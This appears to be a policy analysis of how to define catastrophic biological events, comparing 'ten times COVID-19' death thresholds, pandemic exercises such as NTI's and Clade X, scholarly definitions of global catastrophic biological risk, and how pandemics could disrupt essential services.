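| NTI exercise, final stage | 60 million | 8.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Clade X, end of exercise | 150 million | 21 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Clade X, if vaccine efforts keep failing | 900 million | 129 | 50 | 41 | 33 |
| 1918 influenza, low estimate | 50 million | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1918 influenza, high estimate | 100 million | 14 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1918 influenza, low, scaled to the 2020 population | 219 million | 31 | 12 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
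| 1918 influenza, high, scaled to the 2020 population | 439 million | 63 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| HIV/AIDS, from the start of the epidemic to 2025 | 44 million | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

#### The Nuclear Threat Initiative exercise

In 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise with fourteen senior officials and experts. In the scenario, an extremist group uses AI tools to engineer a virus and releases it. The scenario opens on 15 July 2026 with 54,712 cases and 821 deaths. By its final stage, on 14 August 2027, there are 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths. These figures come from an epidemiological model that two Deloitte analysts built, and they are not precise to the last digit.

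This pandemic misses the threshold on every baseline, though only narrowly on reported deaths. NTI still calls it a "plausible, high-consequence bioterror scenario". If the ten-times rule were the definition of "high-consequence", NTI's flagship AI scenario would not qualify.

That verdict depends on when deaths are counted. NTI's summary gives 60 million as the eventual toll, but in the scenario's final stage deaths are still rising as countries begin to distribute a vaccine. Deaths at that stage come to 7 per cent of the 857 million cases, but about a tenth of cases in the scenario progress to paralysis, respiratory failure and death. If a tenth of those infected died, the toll would reach about 86 million even with no new infections. The event would then pass the threshold on reported deaths but still fall far short on the other three baselines.

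The multiple of 2.2 may also compare two different kinds of count. NTI describes the final figures as recorded cases and deaths. If health authorities in the scenario missed the same share of deaths as real ones did during COVID-19, the full toll would be about 190 million, and the event would be 8.6 times COVID-19 on WHO's excess deaths as well. But a model's output can include every death, so the 60 million may already be the full toll, in which case the lower multiples are the fair ones. A scenario's designers can settle the question by stating which deaths they count.

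The exercise has only about 1.1 times as many cases as were confirmed for COVID-19, but its virus does more damage because it kills a much higher share of the people known to have caught it.

#### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) ran Clade X, a pandemic exercise in which a group releases an engineered virus that has no vaccine. According to the Center, 150 million people die within a year in the scenario, 15 million of them in the United States. Business Insider reports the same global toll, but after 20 simulated months. It also reports that, according to the scenario's creator, 900 million could die if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing.

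Clade X's toll of 150 million deaths is more than twice the threshold based on reported COVID-19 deaths, but below the threshold based on each of the three fuller estimates. Two analysts could therefore both apply "ten times COVID-19" correctly and disagree about whether Clade X qualifies. They would agree that a toll of 900 million qualifies, because it is more than three times even the highest threshold.

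Whether an incident meets the threshold can also depend on whether deaths are counted nationally or globally. The Global Burden of Disease Study estimates 1.21 million COVID-19 deaths in the United States, so the 15 million American deaths in Clade X are about 12 times the national toll. Worldwide, the multiple is only 8.3, based on the same study. An American agency using a national threshold would therefore plan for Clade X, while an international body using a global one could leave it out.

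#### The 1918 influenza

Our World in Data and Guerra both put deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million. Only the high estimate is at least ten times the reported COVID-19 deaths, and neither is close to ten times the excess deaths. Excess deaths are arguably the right comparison, because historians compiled the 1918 estimate partly from excess deaths in different regions and never had a worldwide count of confirmed cases. Guerra compares 50 to 100 million deaths with 7 million, but the first figure is an estimate of the full 1918 toll and the second is an incomplete count for COVID-19. Measured by full tolls, the 1918 influenza was about two to four and a half times as deadly as COVID-19.

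Adjusting for population reverses the result. About 1.8 billion people were alive in 1918, against about 7.9 billion in 2020, so the same share of the 2020 population would be 4.4 times as many people. With that adjustment, the high estimate meets the threshold on every baseline. The low estimate meets it if the baseline is reported deaths or deaths from COVID-19 itself, but not if it is The Economist's figure. With WHO's figure, the low estimate falls just short, at 219 million deaths against a threshold of 221 million. Scaled to today's 8.3 billion people, it rises to about 230 million, just enough to qualify. Six years of population growth should not determine whether a pandemic from a century ago counts as a catastrophe, which is a good reason to treat results this close to the threshold as undecided.

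The case for some adjustment is stronger for older disasters. The Black Death killed 50 to 60 per cent of Europe's population, but Our World in Data puts the European toll at about 50 million, which is below even the lowest threshold. In the century after Columbus reached the Americas, disease, war and slavery reduced the Native American population by about 90 per cent, or 48 million people, which is also below that threshold. A definition based on absolute deaths would rank both disasters below Clade X.

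#### HIV/AIDS

UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) estimates that 44.2 million people have died from AIDS-related illnesses since the epidemic began, with a range of 33.8 to 61.1 million. Even the top of that range is below 70 million, ten times COVID-19's reported deaths, so HIV/AIDS falls short of the threshold on every count of deaths. Those deaths occurred over about 45 years, an average of roughly a million a year. The main COVID-19 estimates cover four years. At its average rate, HIV/AIDS would cause about 4 million deaths in that time, a little over half of COVID-19's reported deaths.

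A rule with no time limit could, oddly, make HIV/AIDS a high-consequence event some ninety years after doctors first identified it. UNAIDS estimates that HIV/AIDS killed 570,000 people in 2025. If deaths continued at that rate, the total would pass 70 million around 2070.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths could bring that date forward to the present, because AIDS has killed many people in early and middle adulthood. On the reported baseline, AIDS already qualifies if people who died of it lost on average at least 1.6 times as many years of life as people who died of COVID-19, which seems likely. On the 18.0 million baseline the ratio would have to be about four, which seems much less likely. The NTI exercise is closer to the threshold, and would qualify on the reported baseline if its victims lost on average 16 per cent more years than COVID-19 victims did.

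### What a usable definition has to specify

Deaths are the most practical unit for a global threshold. Infections can't reach ten times the COVID-19 total in any useful sense, and economic losses depend too much on how governments respond. Planners who are especially concerned about diseases that kill the young could add years of life lost as a second measure. If they let either measure qualify an event, they should say so, because a disease like HIV/AIDS may meet one threshold but not the other.

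A baseline needs a source, an edition and a kind of count. A threshold of "ten times COVID-19's excess deaths" will change whenever researchers improve their models, so a definition should be as specific as "ten times WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, as published in May 2026". The deaths in a new event or scenario should be of the same kind as those in the baseline, because otherwise part of the multiple will reflect differences in how well authorities kept records.

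The definition also needs two time periods. The first determines which COVID-19 deaths count towards the baseline. Ending it in 2023 instead of 2021 raises the threshold by 72 million deaths, by WHO's estimates. The second limits how long a new event may take to reach the threshold. A four-year limit would match the baseline ending in 2023 and exclude slow epidemics, but it would also exclude a disease that spread unnoticed for a decade before killing large numbers. Planners worried about such a disease could start the four years when deaths begin to climb.

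Which territory's deaths are counted matters most when a national government adopts the rule. The United States had roughly 480,000 excess deaths and 350,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths in 2020, according to Our World in Data, so the choice between the two counts matters less there than worldwide. In other countries, a national baseline may not work. Some had fewer deaths than expected during parts of the pandemic, for example because distancing also suppressed influenza, and multiplying a negative number by ten does not give a usable threshold. National baselines would also give countries that controlled COVID-19 well a much lower threshold than countries that suffered badly. A global baseline, expressed as a share of population and applied to each country, avoids both problems.

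Whether to adjust for world population depends on the threshold's purpose. If it measures loss of life, an absolute number makes sense, because each death counts equally regardless of population size. If it marks when essential services may fail, a share of the population is more informative, because services depend on the proportion of workers who remain. The choice matters a great deal when using history as evidence, but hardly at all for forecasts about the next decade, since world population will change by only a few per cent.

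One complete version would be "a biological event that causes at least 220 million excess deaths worldwide within four years of its first known case". Of the events in the table, only Clade X without a vaccine has enough absolute deaths to meet it. Even the high estimate for the 1918 influenza is less than half the minimum, so a planner who adopts this version can't cite 1918 as a precedent. A minimum of 70 million would include 1918 on the high estimate, but 70 million is only about three times COVID-19's full toll.

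## Other definitions of biological catastrophe

Researchers were defining global catastrophes long before COVID-19 became a baseline. Their thresholds range from about 10 million to about 830 million deaths, and some of the best-known definitions include no number.

### Fixed numbers of deaths and dollars

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited the 2008 essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. On the book's website, they write that a global catastrophe must cause serious damage on a global scale. A major earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage would be too small. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) gives their cut-off as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, either of which is enough. In both pairs of figures, one death is equivalent to a million dollars of damage.

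COVID-19 meets Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for catastrophe on lost output and excess deaths, but not on reported deaths. A threshold of ten times COVID-19 is 7 to 27 times as high as theirs, depending on which COVID-19 death count is used as the baseline.

Nine years later, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), by two researchers at the same Oxford institute, loosely set global catastrophic risk at 100 million deaths, ten times the earlier figure. This is the fifth of the paper's six categories, which are incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophic risks and existential risks. An incident kills at most tens of people, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected about one a year. A disaster kills thousands to tens of thousands, and they put the chance of one at about 1 per cent a year. COVID-19 would be a crisis on this scale,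 and so would a pandemic that killed 70 million people. They wanted to compare spending on small and large threats to within an order of magnitude, so the difference between 70 million and 100 million hardly mattered to them.

A fixed death toll is the clearest kind of threshold, provided that everyone counts deaths in the same way. It slowly becomes a smaller share of the population as the population grows. Ten million deaths was one person in 180 in 1918 and is one in 830 today. A fixed dollar threshold shrinks faster relative to the economy. Ten trillion dollars was closer to a sixth of annual world output in 2008 and is about a twelfth now.

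A numerical threshold alone reflects people's fears less well, because it doesn't account for how quickly the harm occurs or what follows it. Under Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, HIV/AIDS counts as a global catastrophe just as much as a pandemic that killed the same number of people in one winter.

### A tenth of humanity

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) instead sets its threshold as a share of the world's population. Its definition, which ScienceAlert quotes, covers events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the people in the world "or have a comparable impact". A tenth is now about 830 million people, nearly four times the threshold based on WHO's count of excess deaths. Including events of "comparable impact" covers catastrophes that kill fewer people, but it makes the definition less clear, since two analysts could easily disagree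 about what is comparable to 830 million deaths.

The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis explains why someone would use such a high threshold in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He writes as a longtermist, someone who thinks it matters enormously how humanity's distant future goes. He is concerned with whether an event could permanently worsen civilisation's future, and his rough indicator is the death of 10 per cent of humanity, which he describes as the upper limit of all recorded disasters.

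Lewis applies the indicator to antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections. One worst-case model estimated 100 million deaths over 35 years and a loss of 2 to 3.5 per cent of world output. He calls this disastrous but excludes it, partly because humanity survived most of its past without antibiotics. It would count under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, since the death toll is ten times their threshold.

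Lewis calls the 10 per cent figure guesswork and acknowledges that others would set the threshold much higher or lower. Some historical evidence supports a higher one. The Black Death killed roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, and civilisation continued. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that individual societies have recovered from losing as much as half their people. But modern societies may be more fragile, in which case 10 per cent could just as easily be too high.

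The main advantage of using a share of the population is that it means the same thing in a world of 2 billion people as in one of 8 billion. Forecasting surveys often use 10 per cent too, sometimes alongside 1 per cent. The main weakness is that the loss of an entire society can be a small share of the world's population. Mexico lost about 80 per cent of its native population in the sixteenth century, after Europeans brought new diseases, yet Lewis notes that the wider collapse in the Americas had comparatively little effect on world population. Today, a disease that killed everyone in Brazil would cause only a quarter of the deaths needed to reach the 10 per cent threshold. Few people would deny that this was a catastrophe, though they might accept that humanity would survive it.

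### The Johns Hopkins definition, clause by clause

Thirteen researchers led by the anthropologist Monica Schoch-Spana tried to define global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) without a numerical threshold. Johns Hopkins's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017) gives the full two-sentence definition.

The first definition covers "events in which biological agents" could lead to disaster. The agent need not infect people, since the Center lists threats to food supplies among its examples. Because of the word "could", an outbreak that health workers stop in time may still have been a GCBR, whereas the ten-times-COVID threshold counts only harm that an event causes or would cause.

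The definition then lists possible origins: natural emergence or re-emergence, deliberate creation and release, and agents "laboratory engineered and escaped". Read literally, this list omits an unmodified virus that infects a laboratory worker, as SARS did in Beijing in 2004. The omission is probably unintentional, because the Center's examples include biological accidents. The definition doesn't mention AI, but it doesn't need to, because an AI-enabled event would still have one of these origins.

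The disaster must also be "sudden, extraordinary, widespread". "Sudden" rules out slow epidemics such as HIV/AIDS, and "widespread" rules out the anthrax letters. "Extraordinary" is used instead of a number, with no indication of how much harm qualifies.

The definition's most distinctive condition is that the disaster be "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. Because the capability is collective, an outbreak that overwhelms one country doesn't qualify if the rest of the world could help stop it.

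The second sentence describes what would happen if the event were left unchecked: great suffering, loss of life, and sustained damage to governments, international relationships, economies, social stability or global security. Read strictly, it requires great suffering, deaths and lasting damage to at least one item on the list. A pandemic that killed tens of millions of people could therefore fail to meet this part of the definition if institutions recovered quickly.

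### What counts as beyond control

An outbreak that qualifies in one decade may not qualify in the next, because the capability to control outbreaks changes. Nobody in the fourteenth century could control the bacterium that caused the Black Death. Antibiotics now cure most patients who receive them early, so an outbreak of the same disease would be very unlikely to qualify today. If antibiotics stopped working, it might qualify again. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues warn in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* that fragile public health systems could also let an otherwise manageable outbreak become a GCBR.

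This property is useful to a health agency, which can take an event off the list by building vaccine factories or training staff, something it cannot do under a definition based only on the size of past disasters. But it is inconvenient for forecasters, because the answer to a question about 2040 would depend on the medicine available then as well as on the disease.

Loss of control is also not enough to make an event catastrophic. Palmer and her co-authors point out that the world failed to contain the 2009 influenza pandemic, partly because of poor vaccine delivery. That pandemic was mild, and only the word "extraordinary" excludes it from the Johns Hopkins definition, so the definition still depends on a judgement about size.

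The word "capability" is also ambiguous when governments could have stopped a pandemic by cooperating but chose not to. If it means what they could have done together, the pandemic was within their capability and doesn't qualify, however many people died. If it means what one could realistically expect of them, the pandemic may well qualify. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' moral reasons to reduce these risks, blames part of the harm of COVID-19 on poor international coordination, and ranks that pandemic well below the biological catastrophes that might still come. The ambiguity would matter in the kind of crisis that planners worry about, because rivalry between states could prevent cooperation.

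### Narrower and wider versions

The Center published its definition with ten commentaries. Palmer and colleagues argue for a wider definition. They would drop the requirement that a catastrophe be sudden, because several events with little individual impact could add up to one. Their examples include recurrent outbreaks in different places and a disease outbreak at the same time as a cyber attack. They also argue that deaths are probably not the best measure of harm. An agent that disabled people for years could cause more economic and social damage than one that killed them, because the patients would need expensive care and could not work.

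This version covers more of what could go wrong but makes it harder to say where one event ends and the next begins. Two unrelated pandemics in the same decade, each five times as bad as COVID-19, might count as one catastrophe under Palmer's approach, but neither would meet the ten-times-COVID threshold.

The Open Philanthropy Project, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credits with funding its work on GCBRs, used a narrower definition. It counted only catastrophes that could permanently change the course of civilisation in a way that undermined its long-term potential. Some of its staff thought this would take at least 100 million deaths, and probably many more, partly because the 1918 influenza had brought no obvious change of that kind.

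Jaime Yassif, who wrote Open Philanthropy's commentary, later moved to NTI. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines GCBRs as events of tremendous scale that could severely damage civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival. It calls COVID-19 a "warning shot". It reserves "GCBR" for the worst cases and uses "high-consequence biological event" for a wider class that includes COVID-19.

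Nancy Connell, a microbiologist, took GCBRs to be a subset of global catastrophic risks. *The Challenge of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Connell, 2017) cites the 2016 report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues as one effort to build a framework for them. If GCBRs are a subset of the risks in that report, the Johns Hopkins definition implies a minimum of a tenth of humanity killed, or comparable harm, though its wording gives no number.

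### What experts had in mind

The disagreement went well beyond the commentaries. The Johns Hopkins team interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries over six months in 2017 and reported the results in *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019). The interviewers first described a global catastrophic risk as something that could affect the whole human species or radically change the course of civilisation, then asked for definitions and examples of a biological one.

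Most interviewees named natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza or the Black Death. Some named the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed a little over 11,000 people, about as many as the earthquake that Bostrom and Ćirković had used as an example of an event too small to qualify. Others named malaria, dengue and HIV/AIDS, because they kill millions of people over time, or diseases of crops and bees. A historian described how syphilis in Hawai'i had reduced fertility for generations, a harm that death counts miss. Interviewees who worried about engineered pathogens tended to set a higher bar. They thought no natural pandemic had ever destroyed humanity's ability to adapt and move on, so they did not see natural pandemics as the real danger.

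These interviews predate COVID-19, and the sample was small. Still, specialists who had just heard the same description gave examples as different as Ebola and the Black Death, so a definition without a number is unlikely to produce consistent answers. Adding a number would not resolve the disagreement either, because several interviewees cared less about how many people die than about what happens afterwards. Deaths and illness were the only measure that most interviewees agreed was critical.

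Some interviewees objected to the category itself, saying that the term GCBR can be divisive because people do not usually take it to include the diseases that already burden poorer countries. The ten-times-COVID threshold is open to the same objection. Malaria will never meet the threshold within four years, so a country where malaria kills thousands of children every year may see little reason to adopt it.

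One expert thought sharp thresholds were a mistake for a different reason. The expert argued that large outbreaks grow from small ones that people failed to control, so anyone who fears 5 billion deaths should also care about 5,000 deaths. That is a good argument for funding ordinary outbreak response, but forecasters still need a threshold.

### The definition in US law

ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises a Senate bill that defined global catastrophic risk for the US government as the risk of events consequential enough to "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". Congress enacted a version of the bill in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act.

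The three verbs differ greatly in severity, and because they are joined by "or", the mildest is enough to meet the definition. COVID-19 arguably did significant harm at the global scale, so it may qualify. A sceptic could reply that it harmed a great many people without harming civilisation, and the definition doesn't settle which view is right.

The vagueness matters less than it would in a criminal statute or a safety rule for companies, because the bill mainly called for a committee and a report. The introduced text on the U.S. Congress website lists the head of NASA and the chair of the Federal Reserve as members, so its drafters wanted the committee to look at much more than disease. A loose definition lets officials with such different responsibilities agree on what to study, but it would be much less suitable for deciding when a government must act. The definition is fairly stable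 because it doesn't depend on prices or population, although people's idea of what harms "civilisation" may change.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

The same bill called for an assessment of "global catastrophic and existential risk", naming the two separately. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, such as extinction or a collapse from which the survivors never recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risks as the subset of catastrophic risks that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. In Chin's usage, a catastrophe involves something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

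The death toll alone therefore does not make an event existential. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be catastrophic by any of these definitions, but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. In their calculations, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that only a tenth of attacks killing more than 5 billion people would eventually lead to extinction.

Philosophers disagree about the details of how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define it *ex post*, by what actually happens, or *ex ante*, by what one could expect at the time. Imagine a plague that leaves a few million people with an even chance of rebuilding civilisation. On an *ex ante* definition, the plague might already be an existential catastrophe, because it has destroyed much of the future's expected value. On an *ex post* definition, nobody could tell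 whether it was one until the survivors had succeeded or failed.

Researchers separate extinction from smaller catastrophes because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing the risk of extinction could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller risks, even on conservative estimates. That reasoning gives little support to the ten-times-COVID threshold, because humanity has survived worse. Even with the highest of the main baselines, the threshold is the death of about 3.3 per cent of the world's population. The case for planning for such an event has to rest mainly on the deaths and other harm it would cause among people now alive.

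### One pandemic under each definition

In a hypothetical pandemic, a new virus kills about 1.2 per cent of today's world population, causing 100 million excess deaths over two years before a vaccine brings it under control. Governments stay in place, and the world economy takes five years to recover.

| Definition | Cut-off | Does the pandemic qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | About 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars | Yes | Ten times the minimum number of deaths |
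| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | About 100 million deaths | Just | Exactly on a line they drew loosely |
| Ten times COVID-19, reported deaths | 70 million deaths | Yes, on the raw figures | 14 times the baseline, but the two counts differ in kind |
| Ten times COVID-19, WHO excess deaths | 221 million deaths | No | 4.5 times the baseline |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | A tenth of humanity, or comparable impact | No | About an eighth of the deaths required |
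| Johns Hopkins | Beyond collective control, with lasting damage | Probably | Two years without control and five of economic damage |
| US Senate bill | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | Probably | "Significantly harm" is a low bar |
| Yassif and colleagues | Severe damage that might jeopardise civilisation's survival | Probably not | Institutions survive and the economy recovers |
| Existential risk | Loss of humanity's long-term future | No | The survivors recover |

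Whether an event qualifies can depend on its circumstances as well as its death toll. If the 100 million deaths were spread over 35 years, as in the model of antimicrobial resistance, the event would still meet both fixed cut-offs. However, it would not be sudden enough for the Johns Hopkins definition, and it would fail a version of the ten-times-COVID threshold with a four-year limit. If the pandemic lasted two years and brought down several major governments, the case under the Johns Hopkins definition and the Senate bill would be much stronger, and Cotton-Barratt's "comparable impact" might also begin to apply. The ten-times result would not change if planners counted only deaths.

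*No Place to Hide*, a paper on regional resilience, describes GCBR scenarios in which direct deaths could number in the tens to hundreds of millions or more. Every version of the ten-times-COVID threshold falls within that range, so the threshold is not unusually high or low. It most closely resembles Bostrom and Ćirković's cut-off because both are numbers of deaths, and it is as clear and stable as theirs once someone sets the baseline.

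The Johns Hopkins definition better reflects the concerns of the experts who feared unrest and political collapse, but two careful people could disagree about whether a given pandemic meets it. An agency could use both definitions by using a fixed death toll to choose scenarios and then asking whether governments and companies together could control each one. A scenario with 100 million deaths and no realistic means of control might then deserve higher priority than one with 250 million deaths that existing vaccines could largely prevent.

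## Societal disruption and systemic destabilisation

A pandemic harms many people who never catch the disease. If a school stays shut for a year, its pupils lose a year of lessons, and if nobody delivers insulin, people with diabetes die. Excess-death counts include the diabetes deaths but not the lost schooling. They also don't measure whether a country still has working power stations, waterworks and police, which some experts in the Johns Hopkins interviews cared about more than the number of deaths.

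### Illness, interruption and spreading failure

Illness and death are the direct harm. Societal disruption is the interruption of work, schooling, trade and services because people are ill, afraid or under government orders to stop. Systemic destabilisation means that failures spread from one essential system to others and continue after the first shock has passed.

A region is disrupted if influenza puts a third of its tanker drivers in bed, so that filling stations run dry and commuters stay at home. The failure spreads if the fuel shortage also stops deliveries of chlorine, because the waterworks may then shut down and hospitals may close for lack of clean water. The disruption is still temporary if everything restarts when the drivers recover, but the region is destabilised if the waterworks stays shut because its own staff have left the area.

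*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, traces a longer chain of dependencies for the United States. Feeding 340 million people takes fertiliser, fertiliser plants need electricity, and power stations need fuel. Fuel companies need pipelines and vehicles, which depend on telecommunications and policing.

Governments can also cause disruption before a disease has killed anyone locally. In spring 2020 they closed schools to more than 90 per cent of the world's pupils, including those in countries with hardly any cases.

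### Ten times the deaths, but how much more disruption?

Some kinds of disruption cannot increase tenfold. The International Labour Organization estimated that the world lost 8.8 per cent of its working hours in 2020. Ten times that would be 88 per cent, with nearly everyone idle for a year. School closures also have a limit, because schools that are already closed cannot close again. A pandemic ten times as deadly as COVID-19 might bring longer and stricter lockdowns, but these kinds of disruption would probably grow much less than the death toll.

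Essential services can absorb some staff absences but fail suddenly when too many people are ill. For example, a power-grid control room might have twelve trained operators and need eight. Customers wouldn't notice if one operator were ill, but if five were ill, the room couldn't run safely and a million homes might lose power. The increase in blackouts can't be expressed as a multiple because it starts from zero.

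A definition that includes disruption needs to describe an actual level of failure, such as a month without mains water. "Ten times the disruption of COVID-19" would be a poor threshold because it doesn't describe one.

### The Geneva Paper's route from fear to collapse

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes how a severe pandemic could bring down a society. It starts from the fact that most people can avoid infection in a lockdown by staying indoors only while others keep leaving home to deliver food and run the water supply, the power grid and the police.

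If the disease is deadly and contagious enough, essential workers also have good reason to stay at home, since they could catch it and infect their families. Once too many of them have died, fallen ill or refused to work, some households run out of food, water or heating. People from those households go out to look for supplies, spreading the disease and disrupting the remaining services. More workers then stay away, and law and order breaks down.

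Many of the deaths would then come from the collapse. Gopal and colleagues estimate that losing the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser would by itself cause 3 billion people to starve.

Gopal and colleagues divide workers by how soon their absence would harm society. "Primary essential" workers provide food, water, power and law enforcement. "Secondary essential" workers make the parts and do the repairs that keep those services going, so a country can manage without them for weeks or months. Doctors and nurses form a separate "life-saving" group. Without them, everyone who needed urgent care would die, but most people would survive, whereas most would not survive without food or water. Gopal and colleagues would therefore give protective equipment to the first two groups before medical staff if there were not enough for everyone. They acknowledge that a lack of health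 care might discourage other people from going to work.

They say that society could collapse even if the real risk of infection were low, as long as essential workers believed it was high. Services might therefore begin to fail when the disease had killed relatively few people. Anyone applying a threshold based on deaths at that point would put the event far below ten times COVID-19, though the eventual toll could be many times higher than that threshold.

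In their other scenario, a disease spreads widely with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later. They are less sure how people would react to learning that they and almost everyone they knew had caught it. People might work together or withdraw in despair, and their reaction could depend on whether there was any prospect of a treatment.

The argument is weakest on whether essential workers would keep working. Gopal and colleagues state flatly that societies "will collapse" if too many of these workers are lost, but they list as open questions how likely the workers are to risk their lives and how their willingness changes with the fatality rate. Without answers, nobody can say what fatality rate would start a collapse. Governments could also try to keep services running by offering high pay or sending in soldiers, whom Gopal and colleagues expect to take over some policing. Workers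 also have a reason to stay, since their own families need the water and electricity they provide. The paper describes how a severe pandemic could lead to collapse, but gives little basis for estimating how likely that is.

### RAND's estimates for critical functions

The US government lists 55 National Critical Functions, capabilities the country must maintain to avoid serious damage to national security and public health. Patel and colleagues estimate that about 16 million "vital workers" run these functions, roughly one American in 21. The figure is the average of two 2007 estimates by a government advisory council, adjusted for growth in the labour force.

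They aim to keep at least half of these workers from being incapacitated. They call this cut-off arbitrary, but reason that employers could cope if a small fraction of staff were missing, but probably not if most were.

The study combines a nearly worst-case disease, which kills everyone it infects, with a nearly best-case response. The government acts immediately after the first death, everyone except vital workers avoids contact outside the home, and a vaccine is available to the whole population 130 days later. No vital worker stays away from work out of fear or to look after a relative.

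In the "fast" scenario, infections double every 3.43 days, an estimate for China's Hubei province after its first strict lockdown. Infections grow from one worker to 8 million, half the vital workforce, in about 23 doublings. That happens by day 79, well before the vaccine arrives. The time is calculated as *d* × log₂(*n*), where *d* is the doubling time and *n* is the ratio of final to initial infections.

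In the "silent" scenario, nobody notices the disease at first, so nobody takes precautions. Infections double every 1.6 days, and half the population is infected by day 44. The "saturating" scenario has no close historical precedent. The organism multiplies in the environment, so outdoor air becomes dangerous and the whole population needs protection for at least a year.

The choice of 50 per cent makes little difference to the dates. In the fast scenario, a cut-off of 25 per cent would bring the date forward by one doubling, to day 75, and a cut-off of 10 per cent would bring it forward to day 71. A bigger problem is that infections in the model keep doubling at the same rate until the end. A real outbreak would slow as fewer people remained to infect, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge.

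Their fast scenario also shows that critical functions could fail below the ten-times-COVID threshold. RAND's cut-off of half the vital workforce is 8 million people, less than seven times the 1.21 million American COVID-19 deaths in the Global Burden of Disease Study. If the rest of the population stayed safe at home, the United States could pass that cut-off before its deaths reached ten times the national COVID-19 toll.

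Better preparation could move that point. For the fast scenario, Patel and colleagues recommend 16 million reusable respirators and enough equipment to clean the air in vital workplaces, for example 10 million portable filters. They estimate that this would cost the government about $1.8 billion if bought within a year, or $0.9 billion over a longer period. For the silent scenario, they add early detection through nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater, which would together cost about $260 million a year. For the saturating scenario, they mainly recommend research into shelters and protective suits. They conclude that defence against such threats should not be considered impossible, though they describe their figures as rough.

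The RAND study doesn't test the Geneva Paper's main claim, because it leaves out fear. Patel and colleagues expect fear would keep many people from work in a real event, but they exclude it to study equipment separately from behaviour. The two works are also not fully independent. Kevin Esvelt, one of the Geneva Paper's four authors, described the threat categories that the RAND study draws on, and Open Philanthropy helped fund both.

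### What happened during COVID-19 and in 1918

COVID-19 provides some evidence about mass absence from work. According to Gopal and colleagues, the Omicron variant infected a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection. In a US Census Bureau survey at the start of January 2022, about 8.8 million people, or roughly one worker in 18, said they were not working because they had COVID-19 symptoms or were caring for someone who did. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some schools closed, but power and water supplies continued.

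Far fewer people were absent than had been infected, because most recovered quickly and they did not all fall ill in the same week. Infection of half the workforce is therefore a sensible warning level only for a disease that kills or disables most of the people it infects. In 2006, US pandemic planners had advised companies to prepare for much higher absence than occurred, with up to 40 per cent of staff away during the worst weeks.

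Meat processing came closer to a serious failure. In spring 2020, outbreaks closed large American slaughterhouses, and daily processing of cattle and pigs fell to about 40 per cent below the previous year's level. Farmers had to kill pigs they couldn't sell, and shops limited purchases and raised prices. Output had largely recovered by the summer. Production was vulnerable because it depended heavily on a few very large plants, but the disruption did not spread to the rest of the food supply.

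We can learn less about fear from these examples. Most essential workers kept working during COVID-19, but the virus killed far fewer than one in twenty of the working-age people who caught it. Ebola is a harder test of whether people will keep working, because it kills about half its patients. During the 2014 epidemic, many clinics in Liberia and Sierra Leone closed or lost staff because health workers had died or were afraid to come in, and patients with other diseases went without treatment. Both governments survived with a great deal of foreign help, which might not be available in a global pandemic.

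The 1918 influenza killed a larger share of the population than COVID-19 did, including many young adults. In Philadelphia, so many operators were absent that the telephone company asked customers to make only essential calls, and the city struggled to bury its dead. Yet the United States held congressional elections that November. Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people, mostly within two months. The colonial administration remained in place, but its failure to keep the disease out fed lasting resentment and strengthened the later movement for independence.

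A society can lose a large share of its people and keep its institutions, at least when the worst is over within weeks. A modern city might still not cope if the crisis lasted six months. Many families in 1918 grew some of their own food and heated their homes with coal, while a city today depends on electricity for its water, shops and communications. The Geneva Paper's route to collapse remains possible but untested, because no pandemic in the past century has involved a disease both highly lethal and widespread.

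### Measuring lost services and recovery

Lost output is the easiest measure to compare between countries. But besides the problems that arise with COVID-19's economic cost, it can understate the loss of essential services that are cheap. A household pays very little for a month's tap water, for example, but can't do without it.

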